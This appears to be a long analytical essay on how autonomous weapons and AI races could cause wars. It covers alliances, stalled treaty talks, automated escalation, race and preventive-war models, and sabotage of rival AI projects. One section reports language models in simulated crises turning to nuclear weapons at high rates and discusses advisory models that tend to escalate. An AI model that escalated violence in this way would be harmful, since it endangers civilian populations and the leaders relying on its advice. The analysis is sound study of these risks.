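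These careful judgments leave open whether autonomous weapons make the smaller wars more common. According to the paper, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. Drones spread during the same years, but that is far from enough to show that they caused the rise.

### Allies and suppliers

An alliance can prevent a war by threatening an attacker with several opponents, but it can also turn a war between two states into one among many. Kempkey and colleagues cite Paul Huth's study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally. The opponent escalated anyway in 41% of them. Huth studied crises, so the figure leaves out commitments convincing enough to prevent one and probably makes alliances look less effective than they are.

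The most dangerous commitment today may be the mutual defence treaty between the Philippines and the United States. Chinese pressure on Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea, could trigger it. If one side's drone sank a boat there, China and the United States, both nuclear powers, would within hours face the question of who had to respond.

Uncrewed weapons make it cheaper to support an ally, which makes it easier for states to change allies. In the Sahel, three military governments expelled French troops and turned to Russian paramilitaries. Kempkey and colleagues expect such shifts to become faster and more frequent, because a new patron can send drones instead of soldiers. Opponents may then want to test whether the new patron will keep its promises. Azerbaijan did something similar in 2023, when it moved against Armenian interests in Nagorno-Karabakh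 while Armenia's ally Russia was busy in Ukraine. If Sterbenz and Trager are right that sending machines does little to show that a state is willing to lose people, a patron that sends only drones will have trouble convincing anyone that it would fight.

Indirect support can also keep a conflict small. From 2014 to early 2022 Russia fought in the Donbas largely through proxies, which let it pursue its aims there without a direct confrontation with the West. Tension with NATO rose sharply when Russia invaded openly. A state that can deny its involvement can back down more easily, and unmarked drones may make involvement easier to deny.

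An army that depends on foreign drones needs munitions, spare parts and sometimes foreign crews, and a supplier that withholds them can shorten or limit a war. This power is greatest when the army has only one supplier. In Sudan, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026), the army gets its drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, and its opponents, the Rapid Support Forces, get theirs through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. If each of the army's four suppliers were 80% likely to respect an embargo, and each decided independently, there would be only a 41% chance that all four would respect it.

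As a result, the war in Sudan has become deadlier. ACLED found that drone attacks killed at least 2,670 people there in 2025, seven times as many as the year before, while the number of attacks rose by 81%. The average attack therefore killed nearly four times as many people. Outside supply has let both sides keep bombing from the air without an aircraft industry of their own, though it didn't start the war.

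### Can many states agree on limits?

States that dislike this trend could agree to hold back together, but that gets harder with each additional state whose restraint matters. In the two-state stag hunt, with the payoffs used earlier, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If restraint is worthwhile only when all the others hold back too, and each state decides independently, each of the others must be about 84% likely to hold back in a group of five states, and about 93% in a group of ten. These figures are too pessimistic for a real treaty, which could survive cheating by a small and distant country, though not by a major rival.

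The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Their group of government experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November, start negotiations on a binding agreement.

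The UN arms conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The expert group will draft it over the next two years, and states will then decide whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

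*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night. Løvold works with Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the news reports describe the same outcome. At about two in the morning, the draft no longer promised a treaty but still had states "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead and left out the prohibitions and restrictions.

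The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". On the arms race, the Red Cross is closer to the truth, because the new mandate doesn't require any state to build fewer weapons before 2029, and either the United States or Russia can still veto binding rules when the mandate ends.

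The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one, JURIST reports. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records broader support for a UN General Assembly resolution, but the Assembly's resolutions on such matters aren't binding. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

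A treaty joined only by willing states would cover fewer of the dangerous pairs of states than its membership suggests. If all 98 states joined, the treaty would bind both sides in only about a quarter of the possible pairs among the UN's 193 members. It would not cover any pair that includes Russia or the United States unless that country changed its position. The treaty could still slow the spread of autonomous weapons to smaller states and make exports to them less respectable, which would matter in regions where most neighbours had joined.

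Even governments that want limits would find it hard to verify compliance. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why arms control is harder for some technologies than for others. Inspectors must distinguish military uses from civilian ones. They must also look closely without learning secrets unrelated to the agreement, which is difficult when a technology is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. AI makes both tasks hard. Much of the same software can serve a delivery company and an army, and an inspector with enough access to find a hidden weapons program might also learn how to defeat the host's other systems.

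Autonomous weapons are particularly hard to inspect. A remotely steered drone can look identical to an autonomous one, and a software update can make it autonomous, so an inspector who finds no targeting software one day can't be sure there will be none the next.

A treaty could limit large drones, launchers and factories without defining autonomy, and inspectors could count them much more easily. Such a treaty would do less to control small drones. DIIS points out that their civilian uses make export restrictions difficult, and that they often reach armed groups by indirect routes that are hard to trace.

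## Could the speed of machines cause a war nobody chose?

In all the models so far, a government decides whether to fight, but two automated forces could exchange fire before either government had made that decision. This would be inadvertent escalation, a rise in violence that neither side intended. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, give the example of uncrewed aircraft or submarines that react to one another in unexpected ways. A state that lets such machines defend themselves may in effect be giving them the power to start a war.

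### From a misread signal to an exchange of fire

Suppose two navies, A and B, patrol a disputed reef with armed drones, and both have switched on an automatic self-defence mode. One of A's drones swerves towards one of B's ships to avoid a fishing boat. B's software classifies the swerve as an attack and shoots the drone down. A's other drones are programmed to destroy whatever fires on them, so they hit the launcher. B's coastal battery detects several launches at once, which look like the start of a large attack, and fires on the crewed ship that controls A's drones.

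If each reply takes ten seconds, the machines can exchange nine replies in the minute and a half that a duty officer might need to understand the first alarm. Sailors are dead by the time the two leaders hear about it. Each state's records show the other as the attacker, although every machine worked properly and followed its instructions.

Even very rare errors could start such a war. If drones from the two sides meet 200 times a day, and the software mistakes a harmless move for an attack in one of every 100,000 meetings, there is about a 52% chance of at least one such mistake within a year.

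What happens after the mistake depends on whether people or machines decide whether to respond. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people respond with force to an apparent attack 10% of the time and machines 90% of the time, and that an incident becomes serious once each side has responded with force twice.

| Who decides whether to answer | Chance that all four answers follow |
| --- | --- |
| People on both sides | 0.01% |
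| Machines on one side, people on the other | 0.8% |
| Machines on both sides | 66% |

When only one side uses machines, the people on the other side have two chances to stop. The table overstates how well this works because it treats each response as independent, though people who have just lost comrades are more likely to shoot back. Even so, the risk rises most when the second side automates.

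Altmann and Sauer, writing in 2017, were among several groups of scholars who feared that people would have no time to stop an automated system before it did serious damage. In December 2026, The Economist warned that robotic systems can make decisions faster than people can assess the consequences, so a clash between two armies using AI could escalate out of control, according to RBC's *Economist предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* (2026) ("The Economist warned of the risk of wars that people will not have time to stop").

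### Why a battle is not a stock market

People who worry about such a war often compare it to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American shares lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes, partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another. In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre warned of "flash wars" that would spiral just as quickly and inexplicably.

In some ways a flash war would be worse than a flash crash, because no authority could halt a battle between two states the way a stock exchange can suspend trading. The deaths would also be permanent, whereas most share prices recovered on the afternoon of the crash.

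In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. Trading programs can react to one another many times a second, while a drone flying at 200 km/h needs half an hour to cover 100 km. Weapons run out of ammunition, and a commander can restrict automatic fire to a small zone around a ship. Cyber attacks are a closer match to the stock market because distance barely slows them, and defenders may have to let software respond without human approval.

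To turn a few minutes of shooting into weeks of war, governments would have to mobilise, resupply their forces and give new orders, and they could refuse to do any of this. A flash skirmish is therefore much more plausible than a flash war. The skirmish would still leave two governments in a crisis with people dead, and the history of drone and aircraft losses suggests that deaths make restraint harder.

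### Why a fast rival makes waiting dangerous

Armed forces generally want to keep control of their weapons, but a faster rival gives them a reason to hand decisions to machines. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary whom Scharre quoted, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' autonomous weapons made bad decisions but made them faster.

Suppose a drone needs one second to aim and fire, and getting a person's approval takes another five. If both sides require approval, each wins about half of the duels between their drones. If one side drops the requirement, its drones fire first nearly every time. The other side then drops it too, and each is back to winning about half, but nobody is left to catch a mistake. A state that requires approval is at no disadvantage against a rival that also requires it.

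According to CNAS, some Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity" for the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control, and some Americans call it "hyperwar". Wars might also be harder to end beyond that point, because a ceasefire order would have to reach the autonomous weapons as well as the generals.

Speed can also make it advantageous to attack first. Suppose a government in a crisis must choose between attacking and waiting. If it waits, the crisis may pass harmlessly, or the rival may attack. The government does better by attacking if it thinks the rival is likely enough to attack. The table shows how likely is enough in four invented cases.

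| Situation | Cost of a war it starts | Cost of a war the rival starts | Attacks if it thinks the rival's attack is more likely than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side has fast forces | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| Only this state has them | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| Both sides have them | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| Both have them, and nuclear forces sure to survive | 95 | 100 | 95% |

When only one side has fast forces, that side expects to lose less in a war but has no reason to hurry, because its slow rival can't do much damage with a surprise attack. When both sides have them, whoever attacks first may destroy most of the other's force before it can respond. Each government also knows that the other has the same low threshold for going to war, which gives it another reason to expect an attack. A slow state facing a fast rival also has good reason to fear a surprise attack, but it gains less by striking first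 because its attack would achieve less.

The fear here concerns the next few hours or days, not the coming years as in preventive war.

In 2019, Horowitz and others described a nuclear version of this danger. If one state's automated systems could find and destroy another's nuclear weapons, or the network used to command them, the second state might fire its weapons in a crisis while it still had them.

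### Cutting corners to win a race

Competition can also push a state to use a system it doesn't yet understand. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to be first to use a technology that could cause a disaster for both, such as an unintended nuclear war. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, use a cautious version, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause the disaster. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it safely, unless its rival has already won.

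A disaster counts as a loss of 1 for each state, and a rival's victory counts as a loss of *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the states. If *e* is 0.9, a state considers its rival's victory almost as bad as a disaster.

A simplified example shows when a state that is behind in the race will risk rushing out an unsafe system. Suppose the state is certain to lose if it waits. If it rushes, it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and some chance of winning. Otherwise it still loses.

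| Chance that the rushed system wins | Enmity above which the state rushes |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.33 |

The most dangerous laggard is therefore one that dreads losing and is capable enough to have a real chance of winning. In the full model, the risk falls if such a state catches up, because it can then build an equally powerful system that it understands better. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, however, the laggard waits while it is behind, and the risk rises if it catches up.

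In the examples that Stafford and colleagues worked through, greater enmity never lowers the risk of disaster, but better engineering can raise it. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. Both states always use their most powerful version of the technology when its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17% per attempt. When that chance is above about 20%, they use only a cautious version if they draw level. With the paper's other settings, the overall chance of disaster is about 4% if the powerful version has a 22% risk per attempt. If engineers reduce that risk to 16%, the overall chance rises to about 17%, because the powerful version is now safe enough that both states always use it.

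The paper's main results still hold when there are more than two racers, and when a disaster harms only the state that caused it. Its example of such a disaster is the rapid American move from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

Stafford and colleagues warn against treating the model as a general recommendation to help a dangerous laggard catch up, or to help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They suggest that reducing enmity or persuading both sides not to use the technology may work better.

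In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) asked what happens when states learn how capable their rivals are. States compete less if they discover that they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically to win if they discover that they are close. Overall, openness lowered the risk except in very decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. Close races are dangerous in this model but can be relatively safe in the earlier one by Stafford and colleagues, probably because a state that catches up in the earlier model has also learned how to make its system safer.

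An experiment gives some support to the idea that competitors who fall behind become more dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but it also added to the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players chose it more often when they had fallen behind or after their opponent had chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Their attitudes to risk had less effect on their choices.

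These patterns come from exploratory analyses, so they need replication. The players also risked only their own reward, not a catastrophe for both sides, and governments, unlike the players, have advisers and months to think. But the patterns are consistent with the fear that each side's haste encourages the other's.

### RAND's wargame

RAND's 2020 wargame, reported by Wong and colleagues, set China against the United States and its allies Japan and South Korea in a future East Asian conflict, with large autonomous forces on both sides. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, published an account of the moves.

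China first announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyber attack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. American and Japanese ships then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences on fully automatic, while China only watched.

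China next sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, on its AI's advice. The American side could not understand why, and the blockade failed. China then moved to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of the uncrewed aircraft, but nobody had died so far.

The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the islands, causing damage and casualties. The allied ships withdrew out of range and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

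RAND's summary lists inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems among the game's results. The published moves suggest that misunderstanding contributed at least as much. The American players couldn't interpret a blockade designed by a machine, and China may have thought it could destroy uncrewed ships and aircraft without much risk. Sinking the submarine and attacking the fleets, the steps that killed people, look like the players' choices rather than automatic responses that no one had time to stop. Unlike the teams in Lin-Greenberg's reconnaissance wargame, these players responded to the loss of drones with lethal force.

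RAND's researchers concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. The allies in the game were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But China's reliance on machines also gave it the initiative, and the allies spent much of the game reacting. If real commanders concluded that relying on machines gives them the initiative, they would be under more pressure to delegate decisions to machines.

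Players also changed the autonomy settings on their weapons to show resolve. A government might make a threat more believable by letting its weapons fire without approval, but it would then have fewer ways to stop an accident. RAND added that machines would probably be worse than people at recognising signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

One game can't show how much of the escalation the machines caused, and RAND called the study exploratory. The same players might have escalated just as far with crewed ships and human advisers. To measure the effect of automation, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, with and without automatic systems.

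### Language models in simulated crises

Language models make it easy to simulate a crisis many times. In Kenneth Payne's study at King's College London, models played out international crises and turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). In February 2026, the New York Post called the models "bloodthirsty" and more willing than people to start a nuclear war.

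A percentage like this depends on whether each turn or each game counts as one case. If a model has a 14% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, about 95% of 20-turn games will include at least one use. Saying that the model chooses nuclear war 95% of the time it has the choice would be misleading.

The figure also needs a human comparison, because people in wargames may use nuclear weapons more readily than real leaders do. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with players simulated by language models in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is more useful for its design than as a guide to current systems.

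Even a good comparison would be weak evidence about states. A model loses nothing when its imaginary country is destroyed, whereas a president has a family and a population to protect, and generals who may object. The person who writes the scenario also decides which options the model is given. No government has put a language model in charge of its nuclear weapons, and AI Frontiers gives good reasons to think that none will. Nobody has data from a nuclear war to train it on, an enemy could try to manipulate its inputs, and political leaders do not want to give up the most important decision they could make.

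The simulations are more relevant to AI that gives advice. Erskine and Miller expect existing AI to influence decisions about going to war mainly by predicting what an adversary will do or recommending a response. In late 2024, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI agreed to make their models available for American defence or intelligence work. A model that tends to escalate could affect decisions there even if a person always made the final choice.

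People often defer to such advice. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which participants monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Participants with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed problems that the aid did not report, and followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments. Misplaced confidence of this kind has already killed people in war. In 2003, American Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified.

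### Nuclear weapons and human control

The best-known argument for keeping people in control of nuclear weapons comes from the Soviet false alarm of 1983. An early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. If the response had been automatic, no one would have made that judgment. Horowitz points out that software for detecting a nuclear attack would have to be trained on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones, and that this makes another false alarm more likely.

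Governments have sometimes given up some control for fear that an attack would leave them unable to respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not answer, it would pass authority to local commanders and send out the order to fire. As Stafford and colleagues describe, President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without asking him. He knew that this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command".

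Horowitz's main conclusion is that the pressure to automate depends on how sure a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. If enough of each side's weapons would survive, a government gains little by striking first and can wait for better information (see the last row of the table on attacking first). Horowitz suggests that this is partly why the United States has shown little interest in automating its nuclear forces, and that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, whose forces are more vulnerable, might be more tempted.

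AI could make those forces more vulnerable by tracking mobile missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts this will happen soon. An attacker would have to find nearly all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and a launcher travelling at 40 km/h covers 10 km in 15 minutes. Tracking submarines would require large numbers of sensors with better batteries and communications than exist today. These are engineering problems, so they could be solved, and a state might panic before then if it merely believed its submarines were no longer hidden.

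AI can also give leaders more time. AI Frontiers estimates that they have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response, and warns that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut this to less than 10. Suppose leaders have 8 minutes and analysts need 5 to confirm a launch. Software that confirmed it in 1 minute would leave leaders 7 minutes to think instead of 3. This helps only if the software is right and leaders trust it as much as its accuracy warrants. Horowitz expects people to trust new systems too much at first, then too little after some failures, and to judge them accurately only with experience, which would make the early period the most dangerous.

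The major powers agree that a person should decide on any nuclear launch. Presidents Biden and Xi said so in November 2024, and American law also calls for it. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. People also chose the most recent large war, the 2026 war with Iran. American forces used AI to help strike more than 10,000 targets in its first four weeks, but nothing has linked the decision to start the war to AI.

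This is a strong reply to the fear that a machine will launch a nuclear war by itself, but a weaker one to the danger that automated conventional forces will create a crisis or that software will mislead the people in charge. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls human control of launches necessary but insufficient. It argues that commanders under pressure may get a menu of responses written by an algorithm that leaves out more creative solutions. It also warns that autonomous weapons might attack sites connected with an enemy's nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation. According to the article, India attacked such infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such an attack need not lead to disaster, but one case is weak evidence of what would happen in another.

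Rivals can reduce the danger without giving up their weapons. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, and Arms Control Today proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block actions leading to nuclear escalation. Experts who played a CNAS and Hoover Institution wargame with uncrewed fleets on both sides thought the United States should adopt safety rules even if China refused, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. The invented example of the two navies supports their view. If only one side required a person to approve each return shot, the chance of a serious exchange would fall from 66% to 0.8%, although that side would lose more drones in a real attack.

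## Could a state attack to stop a rival from pulling ahead?

An arms race can also lead a government to start a war on purpose because it expects to be weaker later. In the earlier bargaining example, A preferred to fight at once because B could not promise to keep to the settlement after finishing its new weapons. Whether an attack makes sense depends on how far the odds of winning are about to shift, how much the rising state can concede before then, and how much a war would destroy.

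### How large must the shift be?

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, built on Fearon's work to state the condition simply. Two states divide benefits worth 1 a year. If they fight, the winner gets all the benefits from then on, but the war destroys a share *d* of them. The rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ and will then stay at the new level. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when

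Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the war destroys.

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 40% to 60%, and war would destroy 10% of the benefits. The shift in power times the share of the benefits that survives a war is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. This is more than the 0.10 that war destroys, so the declining state attacks. If it fights now, it wins with probability 0.6 and expects 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the benefits a year. If it waits, the rising state can expect 0.54 from a war and will accept nothing less, which leaves the declining state 0.46.

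The rising state can try to prevent an attack by offering its rival a larger share of the benefits. Before the shift, it can offer at most the whole first year's benefits, worth 1. The declining state would then be 0.46 better off than under war in the first year but 0.08 worse off in every later year, so its losses would cancel the first-year gain after about six more years. A government that valued next year's benefits at less than 85% of this year's would still accept. A more patient one would want a larger share later, which the rising state has no reason to give once it is strong.

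The declining state in this example attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, a motive Fearon described in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Neither government is uncertain about anything, and neither expects an invasion. Fearon illustrated this motive with Germany in 1914. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise not to. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but Fearon did not think it produced the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

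Powell's condition also shows a danger in making war less destructive. The shift in power has to be larger than *d*/(1 − *d*). This threshold falls quickly as war becomes less destructive, so a smaller shift can lead to an attack.

| Share of the benefits that war destroys | Shift above which the declining state attacks |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
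| 30% | 43 points |
| 50% or more | no shift is large enough |

If autonomous weapons cut the damage from 20% to 10%, a declining state that would once have tolerated a 20-point shift would attack.

### When rivals advance together

The condition depends on how much one state gains on the other, so both states can grow much stronger without either having a reason to attack. Suppose each state's chance of winning is its share of their combined strength, and the rising state has 40 units to its rival's 60. If only the rising state doubles its strength, its chance goes from 40% to 57%, a shift of 17 points. If the rival meanwhile grows to 90 units, the shift is only 7 points, too small to cause an attack when war destroys 10% of the benefits. If both double, each state's chance of winning stays the same.

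A slower shift is also safer, because it leaves more time for concessions. Suppose both governments value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. In the first example, if the declining state accepts one year's benefits and then the poorer settlement, it gets the equivalent of 0.51 a year, compared with 0.54 from fighting. If the shift takes two years and the rising state gives up all the benefits in both, waiting is worth 0.56 a year, which is better than attacking.

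Drone fleets mostly resemble the slower case because factories take time to build and rivals can copy what they see. Software updates are closer to the sudden shift in the first example. Fearon noted that a rising state may want to give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. A country ahead in AI could share its technology or limit its computing power, but this would reassure a rival only if the rival could verify that it had done so.

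### Would advanced AI shift power that far?

Fears of preventive war over AI mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence often assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.

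Katzke and Futerman used this assumption to argue against racing. If other governments know it is true, they will see the leading project as a threat to their survival. They may then attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeds, hoping to keep the fighting limited.

A country could avoid being attacked if its rivals hadn't realised what superintelligence can do, but then they wouldn't be racing to build it. It could try to hide its progress, but its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Katzke and Futerman also pointed out that good security can backfire, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the research have more reason to attack.

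They treat the race as a stag hunt because of these dangers. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. The threshold depends on how much worse a race is assumed to be than mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50%.

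Fearon disputes the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would give a state a decisive advantage. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that to escape nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every weapon that survived. Destroying them all at once would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. Even if each of 1,000 independent steps worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only about 37% of the time.

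The defender could make this harder by using decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the defender could move its missile submarines into inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a state from smuggling nuclear weapons into its rival's territory or sending them into the rival's ports by underwater drone.

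If Fearon is right, a full-scale war between nuclear powers could still destroy most of what they value, and in Powell's model no shift in power would then justify starting one. The shift would also be smaller than advocates of racing assume. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, however rich its enemies become.

This argument is about the conquest of nuclear states, and Fearon accepted that AI could still help an attacker take territory elsewhere, for example by disabling American forces at the start of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He also expected that states trying to repair a weakened nuclear deterrent could create new dangers. He had no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he thought this fanciful.

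### What leaders believe

Governments act on the shift in power they expect, whether or not it would happen. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI therefore matter more for deterrence than how close AGI actually is.

Suppose a government is certain that its rival will pull ahead unless it attacks the rival's AI project. The attack may start a nuclear war, which counts as a loss of 100. Otherwise it either stops the project or fails. The table uses invented numbers to show how much risk of nuclear war the government would accept.

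| Loss it expects if the rival pulls ahead | Chance that an attack stops the project | Attacks if the risk of nuclear war is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 50 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.5% |

A government that accepts Fearon's argument would be in one of the last two rows, and one that believes in decisive advantage would be in one of the first two. Mueller therefore advised the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do. That advice is hard to follow because companies exaggerate to attract investment, and officials sometimes repeat their claims. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

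The leading state could also make an attack less likely to succeed by spreading out and protecting its data centres, or it could threaten to retaliate. Mueller warned that protection deters poorly when the attacker has almost nothing to lose, because even a small chance of success then makes an attack worth trying. Threats work poorly if the attacker expects to remain anonymous. He also noted that China might not want to attack. It could let American companies do the expensive research, copy the results and try to put them to better use.

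### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedents are attacks on countries trying to build nuclear weapons. The best known is Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, which killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes such attacks up to about 2012, along with others that governments considered but did not carry out. The table lists his main cases outside wars already under way, but leaves out Libya's plan to avenge Osirak.

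| Attacker and target | Date | Carried out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Soviet Union | 1950s | No |
| United States, China | early 1960s | No |
| Egypt, Israel | 1967 | No |
| Soviet Union, China | 1969 | No |
| Soviet Union, South Africa | 1970s | No |
| Israel, Iraq | 1981 | Yes |
| India, Pakistan | 1982–87 | No |
| Pakistan, India | 1984 | No |
| South Korea, North Korea | 1991 | No |
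| United States, Iraq | 1993 and 1998 | Yes |
| United States, North Korea | 1994 | No |
| Israel, Syria | 2007 | Yes |

Three of the 12 pairs (25%) ended in an attack. Adding the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 raises the share to five of 14 (36%). The true share is probably lower, because a government can keep an abandoned plan secret much more easily than an air raid. The list also doesn't show how often a weapons programme leads another country to consider an attack. Fuhrmann found that this seldom happens without a history of hostility between the two countries.

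The early American debate was partly about the cost of deterrence. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. He wondered whether the country would then have a duty to start the war at the best moment.

The Soviet Union in the 1950s and China in 1969 already had nuclear weapons, and neither was attacked. This fits Fearon's argument and is somewhat reassuring about the United States and China today. But Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, which covers 1941 to 2000, found little sign that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation stopped states from attacking nuclear programmes. States accepted serious consequences when they felt threatened enough. Most of the targets could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons,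 so this finding applies better to an AI race between non-nuclear rivals.

Israel could set back the Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programmes by bombing one main site in each country. American AI development is spread across many companies and data centres, so a single raid would achieve less. An attacker would also find it hard to know when to act. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a study by Bas and Coe, which found that a weapons programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence does. An AI project has no milestone like a first bomb that everyone agrees marks completion.

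States have also used methods short of bombing. At least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programmes, according to a data set described by Georgia Tech. AI researchers could become targets for the same reason.

### Threats of sabotage

Sabotage could let a state slow its rival without a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect major powers to deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb its rival's data centres. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

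MAIM would get around the commitment problem if it worked. The leading state would not have to promise to use superintelligence with restraint, because its rivals would keep it from building any. But MAIM can work only if rivals can see the project and interfere with it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists and other private groups from stealing the technology, yet weak enough for rival governments to get in. Training the most advanced models currently takes many thousands of chips, which makes projects visible and vulnerable, but that could change.

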